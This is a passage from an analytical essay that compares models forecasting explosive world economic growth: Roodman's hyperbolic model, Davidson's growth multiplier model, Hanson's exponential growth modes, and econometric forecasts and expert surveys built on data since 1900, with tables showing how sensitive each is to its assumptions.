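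Roodman puts the probability that output never becomes infinite at about 10^−69. The fitted model has only two possible endings, explosion and decay, so it rules out steady growth forever regardless of the data. Decay takes over from growth only when output is below about $69 million a year, the level at which depreciation and reinvestment cancel. The world economy is about a million times larger than that, so 10^−69 is roughly the chance that a run of bad luck shrinks it to a millionth of its size.

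Even within the model, this probability is imprecise because it depends on the depreciation rate, whose standard error is nearly four times the estimate itself. Raising depreciation by two standard errors, with all else unchanged, would shift the probability by 22 powers of ten, to about 10^−47. Both values are effectively zero, but the probability is too sensitive to ordinary statistical error to be treated as a measurement.

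As Roodman acknowledges, the figure leaves out the chance that the equation has the wrong structure. If someone is 99% sure of the structure, and thinks an explosion is as likely as not if the structure is wrong, their probability of no explosion is about 0.5%, and the 10^−69 adds almost nothing to it. The structure is certainly wrong in one respect, since no economy can produce an infinite amount. If an explosion literally means infinite output, the probability of no explosion is therefore 1.

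### Two centuries that do not fit

A fairer test of the model is to fit it without the later data. Roodman refitted it using only figures up to 1700 and simulated forward to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated this for each later observation, refitting the model to all the data before it. Output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile, even though the earlier data by then included the first part of the industrial revolution. The four observations from 1990 onwards were all low relative to the simulations. The paper dates the start of the low readings to 1960.

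The same pattern appears if one puts Roodman's estimates of *s* and *B* into the equation and compares the growth rate it gives at the start of a period with the growth that followed.

| Period | Equation, at start of period (% a year) | Actual (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1000–500 BCE | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
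| 1820–1870 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2010 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.2 | 3.6 |

The equation overpredicts growth for the first seventeen centuries CE, underpredicts it through industrialization and the post-war boom, and overpredicts it again from the 1980s. If the model were right, each observation's percentile would be independent of the one before, but the errors stay in the same direction for long periods, and Roodman's own test rejects independence (p = 0.007). Davidson's method of sampling past growth rates includes a correction for this persistence in growth.

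The size of the shocks is another weak point. The same *B* governs both the acceleration and the randomness. Roodman accepts this restriction because it makes the equation solvable, but he says it may misstate how random history has been. At the fitted values, the shocks to a single year's growth in 2019 have a standard deviation of about ten percentage points, yet in his annual figures since 1950, world growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3%. The model needs this much noise to fit the abrupt changes of the distant past, and the noise makes forty years of disappointing growth look like moderately bad luck. With shocks of a realistic modern size, the gap between 6.2% and 3.6% in the 2010s would be much stronger evidence against the model.

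Roodman also tried the model on other series. For world population, the median explosion date moves to 2175 because the data include the fall in fertility since von Foerster wrote. For income per person, the median is 2028, but the model fits that series poorly. When simulations of income per person start in 10,000 BCE, the median one explodes before 6600 BCE.

### How far the date moves with the data

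The median date depends on several choices about which observations to use, most of which Roodman tests himself.

| Data | *B* | Median explosion |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
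| Preferred, with old figures lowered | 0.49 | 2050 |
| Preferred, with old figures raised | 0.62 | 2043 |
| Preferred, ending in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 |
| Brad De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 |

Adding 990,000 years to the start of the series shifts the median date by only six years if the modern data are by decade. But with annual modern data, the model fitted to the long series would have given humanity a 98% chance of never taking off. In a batch of 99 simulated histories, one explodes and the other 98 never escape decay. Roodman suggests that either humanity was very lucky, and only species that lucky end up studying their own growth, or the model is missing something substantial, "which surely it is". He prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, partly because language changed how ideas spread and it seems too much to expect the same parameters to hold before and after that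 change.

Starting the data in 1000 CE makes more difference. The data since then imply returns to research, φA, of −1.3, which corresponds to a *B* of about 0.27 under Roodman's conversion formula, half his preferred value. At that value, growth responds much more weakly to the size of the economy.

The choice between annual and ten-yearly data after 1950 moves the median by 26 years. Roodman mildly prefers the ten-yearly data because a boom year tends to precede a slower one. The model does not account for business cycles, so the slower year counts as evidence that growth does not rise with output. His argument is reasonable, but the forecast then depends heavily on a technical decision that a sensible person could make differently.

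The last two rows are the most worrying because they test how the forecast would have held up if made with data ending in 2000. Roodman cut his series off there only to compare it fairly with De Long's, which ends in that year. On Roodman's shortened series, the preferred model gives a median of 2031. Nineteen more years of data pushed the median back by sixteen years, so the predicted date receded almost as fast as time passed. With De Long's figures the median was 2022, which has already passed.

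### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made the best-known case against this approach in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* He argued that estimates of ancient population and output are too speculative to show that growth rose with the size of the economy before modern times, and that the available evidence fits a few distinct jumps, especially the industrial revolution, at least as well as one smooth acceleration.

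Roodman did test how errors in the old data would affect the median date. He first lowered every output estimate, with larger cuts for more uncertain ones, so that output in 10,000 BCE fell to 37% of his original estimate while recent output hardly changed. He then raised the estimates in the same way, which multiplied the earliest figure by 2.7. The median date moved only from 2047 to 2050 with the lower estimates and to 2043 with the higher ones.

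This answers part of the objection by showing that the forecast would hold if all the ancient figures were too high or too low together. But Garfinkel's concern is more about whether growth really picked up between one ancient date and the next, and a correction that moves all the old figures in the same direction barely addresses that. Switching to De Long's series is a better test of the income figures, but De Long based his income figures partly on Kremer's population numbers, which come from McEvedy and Jones for the period between 10,000 BCE and 1900.

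Garfinkel's point about smooth acceleration holds even if one accepts Roodman's figures. Output grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE and by 0.19% a year between 1500 and 1700. The economy had grown about twelvefold between those periods, so with *B* at 0.55 its growth rate should have roughly quadrupled. Almost all the acceleration of the past three thousand years came after 1700.

Roodman defends his model partly on methodological grounds. He argues that a forecaster who says the past follows different rules from the present can explain anything, and should have a good reason for adding a break. He also argues that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and that people living through a slowdown can't tell whether it is permanent or will last a century. He nonetheless grants that nineteenth-century growth seems to have broken with the past, and that richer models, which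 include education and family size, explain both the industrial revolution and recent steady growth better than his does.

A history of jumps would also be cause for concern. In 2000, the economist Robin Hanson modelled the past two million years as a sequence of exponential phases, each much faster than the last, and projected a next phase in which the economy doubles in days. But his projection rests on a handful of transitions. If Garfinkel is right, the long record makes another acceleration conceivable but provides very little evidence about when it would come. That seems to me the fairest reading of the data before 1700, and it means the 2047 date has much less support than one would expect from 35 observations.

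### Roodman's own reading

Roodman treats the infinity in his model as a sign that the equation has left the range in which it works, and he does not expect infinite output in 2047 or at any other time. He thinks the equation fails because a factor it could safely ignore has started to matter, and he suggests three candidates for that factor.

Roodman's model assumes that every invention spreads around the world instantly and in infinitely small steps, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. These delays rule out infinite output but still allow output to become enormous, and Roodman considers AI the most plausible way to get there. The model also fixes the rates at which people save, invest and do damage, although people would presumably change course as their circumstances changed. Nature also limits growth, because the economy runs on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's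 interior.

To explore the third, Roodman returned to his simulated economy with several inputs and let natural resources vary. They renew by 0.1% a year, and production depletes them. At first they renew faster than production uses them, and the growing stock makes the take-off happen about a millennium earlier. Then the economy becomes so large that it consumes resources far faster than they renew. The stock plunges, which drives output to zero.

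He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people in the simulation never respond to the shortage. But the same feedback that produces the explosion also produces the collapse, and a model of accelerating growth does not have to end in infinity. He therefore reads his results as evidence that an economy whose growth depends on its own size is unstable. It tends to move away from a steady path and could either explode or collapse.

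## Forecasting by sampling past changes in the growth rate

In Roodman's model, expected growth depends only on the size of the economy, so forty years of disappointing growth affect the forecast only by leaving output somewhat lower. Davidson thought this put the explosion too early and made the range of dates too narrow, so he built a simpler model in an appendix to his 2021 report. It starts from the world's current growth rate. He measured how much the growth rate changed each time the economy grew by a given factor in the past, and assumed that future changes will be random draws from those past changes.

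He calls it the growth multiplier model. Elsewhere in the report it is called the growth differences model, which is confusing because the model works with ratios.

### The procedure

1. Choose a factor *r* and cut the historical series into periods in which output grows by that factor. With *r* = 2 each period is one doubling, whether it took two thousand years or nineteen.
2. Calculate the average annual growth rate in each period.
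3. Divide each period's growth rate by that of the period before. These ratios are the growth multipliers.
4. Draw one multiplier at random, giving recent ones a better chance, and multiply the current growth rate by it. The result is the growth rate *g* for the next period.
5. Calculate how long that period lasts, which is ln(*r*) / ln(1 + *g*) years.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until growth passes 30%, record the year, and start another run.

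With *r* = 2, Roodman's output series gives fifteen doublings since about 5000 BCE, and so fourteen multipliers. The latest multiplier, 1.19, compares growth in 2000–2019 with growth in 1977–2000. On average, the growth rate has risen by about 40% each time output doubled.

A discount rate controls how heavily step 4 weights recent history. At a rate of 0.9, an observation's weight falls by a tenth each time output halves going back in time. An observation from 1940 then has 73% of the weight of one from 2000, while one from 1820 has 53% and one from 3000 BCE has 23%.

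### One path by hand

Davidson illustrates the procedure with invented figures. Output doubles in each period, growth is 1.5% in the period that ends in 2025, and the past multipliers are 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.5. The table shows one possible run, in which each draw is equally likely to be any of these four values.

| Draw | Growth per year | Years to double | Doubling complete in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 23.4 | 2048 |
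| 1.5 | 4.5% | 15.7 | 2064 |
| 0.5 | 2.25% | 31.2 | 2095 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 15.7 | 2111 |
| 2 | 9% | 8.0 | 2119 |
| 1.5 | 13.5% | 5.5 | 2124 |
| 2 | 27% | 2.9 | 2127 |
| 1.5 | 40.5% | 2.0 | 2129 |

Growth passes 30% in 2127, when output is 128 times its 2025 level. If the 0.5 had come sixth instead of third, with the other draws in the same order, growth would have passed 30% in 2087, 40 years earlier. A low draw causes a longer delay when it comes early, because growth is still slow then and each doubling takes decades.

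### The results

Davidson's preferred settings are *r* = 1.6 and a discount of 0.9. The table shows the resulting dates for the first year of explosive growth alongside those he gives for Roodman's model.

| Chance of explosive growth | Growth multiplier model | Roodman's model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2036 | 2034 |
| 50% | 2093 | 2043 |
| 70% | 2200 | 2050 |
| 90% | Not reached | 2065 |

In about 15% of runs, explosive growth never happens. The early dates hardly differ between the models, but the median differs by fifty years and the late dates by centuries.

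The model starts from actual growth but gives a one-in-ten chance of a growth explosion by 2036, because it measures periods by how much output grows. When growth is fast, a change that once took generations can happen within a few years. Suppose a run starts in 2019 with growth of 3.6% and draws a multiplier of 2 four times in a row. With *r* = 1.6, growth of 7.2% lasts under seven years, growth of 14.4% lasts three and a half, and growth of 28.8% lasts less than two. The fourth draw then takes growth to 58% in 2031. The procedure doesn't allow for the time it takes to build power stations or retrain a workforce, so the early tail is the least convincing part of the forecast.

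Davidson doesn't take the precise numbers seriously, but he thinks they are closer than Roodman's to what the historical record supports, if the theory behind accelerating growth is right. He also says that anyone confident that growth will stay between 1% and 3% for the next decade should lower the probability of an explosion by 2100.

### Why the dates are so much later than Roodman's

Serial correlation is the tendency of growth in one period to resemble growth in the period before. Roodman's model leaves it out, apart from the effect of past growth on the size of the economy. Its shocks are independent, so even if growth has been below the fitted curve for decades, the median forecast returns to the curve immediately. According to Davidson, this gives a median growth rate of 7.1% for 2019, about twice the actual rate.

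The one-variable equation shows how much this matters. The time until growth reaches 30% is the time until output becomes infinite, less the part of it that remains once growth is at 30%:

years until 30% growth = 1 / (*B* × *g*₀) − 1 / (*B* × *g*₃₀)

where *g*₀ is the starting growth rate and *g*₃₀ is 30% growth, both as continuous rates. With *B* at Roodman's 0.55, the second term is about seven years. Growth that starts at 3% takes about 55 years to reach 30%. If it starts at 7.1%, the first term is about 27 years, and growth reaches 30% after about 20. Both cases use the same equation and the same value of *B*, so the 35-year gap comes entirely from the starting rate. This is only an illustration, because it leaves out the random shocks in both models.

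A similar calculation gives a date close to the growth multiplier model's simulated median, which is 2071 with *r* = 2 and no discount. If growth rises by 40% with each doubling of output, *B* is about 0.49, and growth starting from 3.6% in 2019 reaches 30% around 2069. Most of the difference between the two models' medians therefore arises because one starts from the growth rate implied by the long-run curve and the other from the rate economists measure.

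In the growth multiplier model, each new growth rate is a multiple of the last, so a bad period lowers growth in every later period by the same proportion. This widens the range of forecast dates because good or bad luck compounds. Davidson estimates that serial correlation alone delays the median date by 30 to 50 years.

He regards this as an overcorrection and expects growth to return part of the way to its long-run trend. A model in between would let each period's shock carry over in part:

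*R*ₜ = *ε* × *R*ₜ₋₁ + new random shock

where *R*ₜ is the random part of growth in period *t* and *ε* lies between 0 and 1. At zero the shocks are independent, as in Roodman's model, and at 1 they never fade. Davidson did not build this version, but the equation above gives a rough idea of the outcome. Starting from 3.6% and keeping *B* at 0.55, growth takes about 44 years to reach 30% if the shortfall from 7.1% is permanent. If the shortfall, measured as a ratio, halves on a logarithmic scale every twenty years, it takes about 31. Whether the slow growth since the 1970s is temporary or lasting is thus worth a couple of decades, and neither model helps to decide it.

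### How far the settings move the date

The table gives the median date for each combination of discount rate and *r*, and the weight of an observation from 1820 relative to one from 2000.

| Discount | Weight of 1820 | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1.6 | *r* = 1.3 | *r* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2071 | 2084 | 2087 | 2073 |
| 0.95 | 74% | 2072 | 2088 | 2096 | 2084 |
| 0.9 | 53% | 2075 | 2093 | 2108 | 2098 |
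| 0.85 | 38% | 2081 | 2105 | 2130 | 2116 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 2090 | 2130 | 2170 | 2141 |
| 0.75 | 18% | 2100 | 2173 | 2282 | 2182 |
| 0.7 | 12% | 2105 | 2274 | 3756 | 2228 |

The weights follow from the discount rule. Davidson's own table has lower weights in the last two rows, apparently because it uses discounts of 0.7 and 0.6 in those rows.

Davidson rejects discounts of 0.8 or lower because a forecast for the next century or more would then depend mainly on the past fifty years. Within the range he accepts, the discount delays the median by up to about twenty years at his preferred *r*. It moves the 10% date by less than ten years and the late dates by much more.

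He chose *r* = 1.6 as a compromise. At higher values, the periods are too long to show that growth was slower in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Below about 1.5, they are shorter than the gaps in the ancient data, where output sometimes grows by half between one estimate and the next, so growth has to be assumed constant in between. Small values also pick up business cycles, in which a boom and the slump after it cancel out. Because the model draws each multiplier independently, these swings count as evidence that growth can change permanently.

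Starting the data as late as 1600 moves the growth multiplier model's median by only 24 years, compared with 128 for Roodman's model. Starting in 1800 delays both medians by more than 150 years. The last row of this table uses only the data up to 1600.

| Data used | Growth multiplier, 10% | Growth multiplier, median | Roodman's model, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE | 2036 | 2093 | 2043 |
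| From 2000 BCE | 2035 | 2090 | 2046 |
| From 1 CE | 2038 | 2092 | 2051 |
| From 1000 | 2037 | 2082 | 2091 |
| From 1300 | 2037 | 2089 | 2098 |
| From 1600 | 2043 | 2117 | 2171 |
| From 1800 | 2059 | 2302 | 2213 |
| 10,000 BCE to 1600 | 2054 | 2166 | 2951 |

With data from 1000 CE onwards, the two medians are only nine years apart. The later dates for Roodman's model are unreliable, though. Davidson notes that when the data start in 1300 or later, the fitted model implies that the economy loses 8% to 17% of its value each year to depreciation, which is far too much.

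Davidson concludes that three results hold under these changes: the median is decades later than Roodman's, there is a real chance of explosive growth by 2050, and there is also a real chance of none within a century. That conclusion is fair for the settings he varied, but all these tests measure changes in the growth rate as ratios, and that choice matters more than either setting.

### Ratios or differences

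World growth has risen from 0.3% to 3% in the past. If it rose again by the same ratio, it would reach 30%, but if it rose by the same number of percentage points, it would reach only 5.7%.

Davidson acknowledges that using differences would give much later dates. With *r* = 2, growth rose from close to zero to about 3.7% over fourteen changes, an average of roughly a quarter of a percentage point each time. If that continued, growth would take about a hundred more doublings of output, or nearly six hundred years, to reach 30%. Output would then be about 10^30 times its present level, so in practice this version of the model rules out explosive growth.

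Davidson takes the ratios from Roodman's equation. If the growth rate is *s* × *Y*^*B*, multiplying output by *r* multiplies the growth rate by *r*^*B*, whatever the starting level. With *B* at 0.55 and *r* at 2, the multiplier is 1.46, close to the historical average. The equation also justifies measuring periods by output growth rather than by years. Using the equation makes the model consistent with the theory of increasing returns, so it isn't independent evidence for that theory. Davidson acknowledges this, calling the model an adjustment to Roodman's whose choices would look arbitrary on their own.

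The ratios can produce a slowdown as well as an acceleration, since multipliers below 1 would lower the growth rate. They also allow the growth rate to keep rising in proportion to its current level, though no such rise has ever started from 3%.

### Where the 15% chance of "never" comes from

Each time the model draws a multiplier, it adds a copy to the list. If the first draw from the invented list is 1.5, the second comes from 2, 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the chance of drawing 1.5 rises from a quarter to two-fifths.

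Davidson expects the choice to add simulated draws to the list to be controversial. He wants simulated growth to affect later forecasts as real growth would. Suppose growth slows for the next five periods. A forecaster who had lived through them would add five low multipliers to the list and expect further slow growth. A forecast made today about what follows five such periods should match, which requires adding the simulated draws to the list. Roodman's model lacks this property. If output stayed flat for a million years, the model with its present parameters would still forecast a take-off soon afterwards.

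Without the added copies, the 10% date moves from 2036 to 2038 and the median from 2093 to 2090. The 70% date moves from 2200 to 2147, and the chance that explosive growth never happens falls from 15% to zero.

When the list is fixed, every run eventually draws each multiplier in proportion to its weight, so multipliers that raise growth on average will eventually push it past 30%. But if each draw is added to the list, a run that begins with several low multipliers becomes more likely to draw low ones again, and in some runs they dominate permanently. With the invented list of four, this happens in about 16% of runs if recent values get no extra weight.

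The 15% therefore comes from the rule for updating the list, and is not an estimate of how likely resource limits or some other barrier are to hold growth down. Davidson has a good reason for the rule, and a forecast with no chance of permanent slow growth would be hard to defend. But the number depends on how much each draw changes the list, so adding half a copy or two copies of each draw would give a different one.

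### What the list leaves out

Fourteen multipliers, or about twenty when *r* is 1.6, are a small sample. With *r* = 2, around half of them compare periods before 1820, when output estimates depend mostly on rough population figures. Each growth rate is the numerator of one multiplier and the denominator of the next, so an error that makes growth in one period look too high raises the first and lowers the second. These errors largely cancel across the list, but they make the multipliers vary more than the real changes did, and the model can draw a falsely high value several times in a row.

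Population and AI have no explicit role in the growth multiplier model. The link from output to population broke in the late nineteenth century, which Davidson regards as another reason to expect a later explosion than Roodman's model predicts. The growth multiplier model makes no correction for this and reflects the change only as far as it shows up in recent multipliers, which still average above 1 even with steep discounts. *Historical economic growth trends*, by the research group AI Impacts, says that doubling times much below 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machines can replace human labor. Output doubles every 2.6 years at 30% growth, so most of the runs that count as explosive only make sense if something like AI replaces human labor.

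The model has no setting for when such AI arrives, or whether it arrives at all. Someone who is sure that AI will not replace many workers before 2060 should reject the runs in which growth explodes in the 2030s, while someone who expects AI to do so by 2030 would give those runs more weight. The model's forecast averages over these possibilities without an explicit probability for each.

### Hanson's growth modes

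The growth multiplier model does not distinguish smooth acceleration from sudden jumps, since a jump is just a large multiplier. Robin Hanson's older forecast, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times up to December 2000), is built entirely on jumps between eras of steady exponential growth. Hanson used Brad De Long's output series and replaced its oldest figures with newer population estimates, which gave him 54 data points.

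He combined the eras in two ways. The simpler version adds up four exponential curves. Whichever curve is largest dominates the total, and a fast-growing curve that starts out tiny eventually overtakes a slow one. The other version, which he prefers, uses three curves and combines each old economy *x* with the new one *y* as

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

A high value of the power *a* makes the switch to the faster curve abrupt, and a value near zero spreads it over a long time. Economists use this form for inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Hanson estimates *a* at 2.4 for the switch to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labor, and at 0.094 for the switch to industry, which drew workers away from farming but also helped farmers.

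| Era | Doubling time, sum of four | Dominant from | Doubling time, three combined | Dominant from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions fit the series much better than a single curve that runs to infinity. Hanson's best fit of that kind reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%, compared with less than 2% for the growth modes. Some of the improvement comes from the growth modes having more free parameters.

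He assumes that the next era will speed up growth by about as much as earlier eras did, and that it will arrive after the economy has grown by a similar factor. In his preferred version, farming output doubled about 240 times as fast as hunting output, and industrial output doubles about 150 times as fast as farming output did. For a third ratio, he compares hunting with the growth of animal brains before humans, which doubled in size about every 34 million years, some 150 times more slowly than hunting output, though he admits that brain size isn't directly comparable with world output. Applying the three ratios to industry's doubling time of 6.3 years gives an economy that doubles every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

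This is the growth multiplier method with *r* set to a few hundred, so that all of history contains only two or three multipliers, each well above 100.

### What two or three jumps can support

The agreement between Hanson's three doubling times, which he calls remarkable, depends heavily on how he combines the curves. In the sum of four exponentials, the jumps in speed range from less than fourfold to more than 250-fold, and the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years. His preferred version replaces the awkward 58-year era with a gradual transition, which removes the two smallest jumps. This reduces the total squared error of the fit by only 8.5%, so the data give little reason to prefer this version and its more precise forecast.

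The timing is no more certain. In the sum of four, if the industrial era lasts for as many doublings of output as one of the three earlier eras, it ends in 1963, 2032 or 2066. In the preferred version, the dates are 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed before Hanson finished the paper. It is not very surprising that the industrial era outlasted both earlier ones, because if era lengths are random draws from one distribution, the latest of three has a one-in-three chance of being the longest. But once an era has outlasted every earlier one, we can't use the earlier ones to estimate how much longer it will last.

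Hanson's forecasts also changed between versions. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) expected a faster era within about 50 years, with a doubling time of between one month and four years. By December 2000, he wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days within the next century. Later, in the blog post *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected that within a century or so, a change taking less than five years would leave the economy doubling every month or faster. He also called the data on the early eras "pretty poor".

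A doubling time of 6.3 years means growth of nearly 12% a year, a rate the world economy has never reached. Hanson infers it by assuming that the shift to industry is only half complete, so growth should keep rising even without a new era. This can already be tested, because his fitted values imply growth of about 5% in 2000 and nearly 6% in 2026. World growth is a little under 3% and has slowed since the 1960s. This counts against the preferred version of the model and against the 6.3-year doubling time, on which the forecast of a doubling time in weeks depends, though it does not refute the idea of distinct eras.

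Roodman points out that Hanson's model, as a sum of exponentials, implies that the processes behind farming and industry were already growing among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, each at its own constant rate, and only became visible once they were large enough. He also notes that a long enough sequence of jumps in the growth rate leads to a singularity. If each era grows a hundred times as fast as the last and ends after a similar number of doublings, it lasts about a hundredth as long, so infinitely many eras fit into a finite time. Hanson's model can therefore reach a singularity, as Roodman's does, even though it is built from steady growth.

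In the online discussion of Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one commenter complains that almost nobody in this literature, including Hanson, systematically measures how well a model fits. Hanson does report average errors, but he has no statistical model of the noise, so he gives no confidence intervals.

### Steps or a smooth curve

Hanson's model is one of several step-change models, which explain modern growth by a structural transition around the industrial revolution rather than by continuous feedback from a growing economy. Davidson thinks the data are consistent with output growing at a slow, steady rate until about 1500, growth accelerating over the next four centuries, and output then growing at a fast, steady rate. Step-change models usually need more parameters than a smooth curve, but they fit better with economic historians' view of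 the industrial revolution as a break with the past.

He looked for acceleration on either side of that break. Roodman's model gives a *B* of 0.18 using only data up to 1600 and 0.03 using only data from 1800 onwards, compared with 0.55 for the whole series. Davidson takes this as some evidence that growth was speeding up both before and after the industrial revolution. But the results are also evidence against a single smooth curve, which should have about the same *B* throughout, because both periods give a much lower value than the whole series.

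The early estimate is also very unstable. When Davidson started the early data in 5000 BCE instead of 10,000 BCE, *B* rose from 0.18 to 0.50 and the median date for explosive growth moved from 2951 to 2305. A least-squares fit to the data from 10,000 BCE gave a *B* of 0.34, with a standard error of 0.14. Davidson says Roodman's model is very sensitive to small changes in such short series. He thinks the full series looks more like a smooth increase but concedes that it provides very little evidence either way.

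Explosive growth is still possible under the step-change view. Ruling it out requires believing that the steps are over, and Davidson doubts that anyone has good grounds for this. Someone in 1600 could not have pictured the factories and railways that later raised growth, and would have been wrong to conclude that nothing could raise it. Davidson is equally sceptical of Hanson's dates, because structural breaks may follow no pattern, and two or three examples would be too few to reveal one.

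In a rough calculation, the chance of another transition to faster growth by 2100 depends heavily on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Hanson's record contains two transitions, to farming and to industry, in about two million years. If a transition is equally likely in every year, the chance of another by 2100 is less than 0.01%. But the same two transitions occurred over about 27 doublings of output. At 3% annual growth, output will double about three more times by 2100, so if a transition is equally likely in every doubling, the chance is roughly one in five. Hanson and Davidson both count in doublings. Growth models in which new ideas depend on the size of the economy support this choice, but someone who rejects those models has no such reason to make it, and the two past transitions don't show which method is right.

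## Forecasts built on growth since 1900

The standard forecasts of growth to 2100 rely on data since about 1900, so they leave out the long acceleration of growth before then. Many come from climate economics, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and the cost of emitting a ton of it depends on the future size of the world economy. According to *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), the US government from 2010 used five scenarios of population and output. It treated them as equally likely, although they came without probabilities, and assumed that growth would fall in a straight line to zero between 2100 and 2300.

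Economists have since developed statistical models and surveys that do give probabilities. For growth of 30% a year, those probabilities are practically zero.

### Technology and population as inputs

A typical projection without probabilities starts from a production function such as

*Y* = *K*^*α* × (*A* × *L*)^(1 − *α*)

where *K* is capital, *L* is labor, *A* is how productive technology makes each worker, and *α* is about 0.4. The forecaster then works through the century one year at a time.

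1. Take the year's labor from a United Nations population projection.
2. Raise technology by a fixed rate, say 2%.
3. Calculate output from the production function.
4. Set next year's capital to *K* + *s* × *Y* − *δ* × *K*, where *s* is the share of output invested and *δ* the share of capital that wears out.
5. Repeat for the next year.

Capital provides the only feedback, and the production function shows how little it can do:

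growth of *Y* = *α* × growth of *K* + (1 − *α*) × (growth of *A* + growth of *L*)

If technology grows by 2% and labor by 0.5%, together they add 1.5 percentage points to output growth. For output to grow by 30%, capital would have to grow by more than 60% a year. Suppose that capital is worth three years' output, that 5% of it wears out each year, and that people consume nothing and invest everything they produce. Capital then grows by 28% a year at first and output by about 13%. Because capital grows faster than output, investment shrinks relative to the capital stock and growth slows. After ten years output growth is down to a little over 5%, after twenty it is below 4%, and eventually it returns to 2.5%. Since people are already investing everything they produce, no saving rate could raise this economy's growth to 30%.

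The model can produce sustained growth of 30% only if the forecaster enters roughly that figure for technology in step 2. Entering 2% therefore rules out an explosion in advance, as do the 1% and 3% used for the low and high variants.

### Growth as a constant plus a fluctuation

Statistical forecasts estimate the variability of growth from the data. In the simplest version, growth in each year is a constant *μ* plus a random fluctuation. If the fluctuations are independent and have a standard deviation of *σ*, average growth over *h* years has a standard deviation of *σ* / √*h*, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) puts *σ* at 2.7 percentage points for the twentieth century. With that value, the standard deviation of average growth over 90 years is less than 0.3 points, so average growth would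 almost certainly be within a point of *μ*.

This range is too narrow because booms and slumps can last for decades. *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Prediction* (Müller and Watson, 2016) developed a method that allows for slow movements in growth. The method still assumes that growth is second-order stationary, which means roughly that its mean and variability are the same in every era.

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, extended the approach to income per person in 113 countries, which produce 96% of world output. They first removed all swings shorter than about 15 years, which reduced each full series of 118 annual figures to 17 numbers. They then split each country's income into a global path, tied to the average of the developed economies, and the country's own distance from that path. The growth rate of the global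 path, *m*, drifts slowly around its long-run mean:

*m*ₜ = (1 − *ρ*) × *μ* + *ρ* × *m*ₜ₋₁ + new random shock

With *ρ* just below 1, a period of unusually fast or slow growth can last for generations, but growth always tends back towards *μ*. Müller and colleagues assumed that half of any such departure fades within 50 to 150 years. Finally, they simulated the next century many times with different plausible parameter values.

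The median forecast is that world income per person will grow 2.0% a year over the next hundred years, with a two-thirds chance that growth will be between 1.1% and 3.0%. If the distribution is close to normal, its standard deviation is just under one percentage point, so 30% growth is about 28 standard deviations above the median.

The distance depends mostly on how far *m* typically departs from its mean. Müller and colleagues say that 118 years of data contain little information about this, and their estimate after seeing the data is almost the same as their starting assumption. They had restricted the typical departure to between 0.1 and 2 percentage points. Even at 2 points, with mean growth of 1.9%, a growth rate of 30% is 14 standard deviations away. When they widened the permitted range by half, the two-thirds interval widened only to 0.7–3.1%, which puts 30% about 23 standard deviations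 away.

Past growth does not support a forecast range wide enough to make an explosion plausible. For 30% growth to fall within two standard deviations, the standard deviation would have to be about 14 points, and growth would then have shifted by several points every decade, which it did not. If the process that produced growth since 1900 continues, 30% growth is out of the question. The forecast does not estimate the chance that the process will change.

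The same reasoning would have failed badly in 1700. In Roodman's long series, world output growth over the six periods before that year averages 0.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 0.075 points. Growth between 1870 and 1913, at 2.1% a year, was about 27 standard deviations above that average. The comparison is crude because it rests on six periods of unequal length and poor data, and a forecaster in 1700 might have noticed that growth was slowly rising. Still, growth that far above the average occurred within two centuries, so the number of standard deviations from past growth is a poor guide to what can happen once growth has a new cause.

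### A survey of economists

*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a low-frequency statistical forecast of this kind with economists' judgment. The economists' answers imply average growth in world income per person of 2.1% a year to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

The survey asked each expert for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average annual growth in real GDP per person, for the world and for major regions. The researchers fitted a normal curve to each expert's five numbers and another to the group's averages. The slides from 2015, when 11 experts had replied, show how much the experts disagreed. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted curves.

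| Expert or group | Mean | Standard deviation | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 4.3% | 1.2 | 5.8% |
| Widest range | 0.6% | 2.2 | 3.4% |
| Narrowest range | 2.3% | 0.2 | 2.6% |
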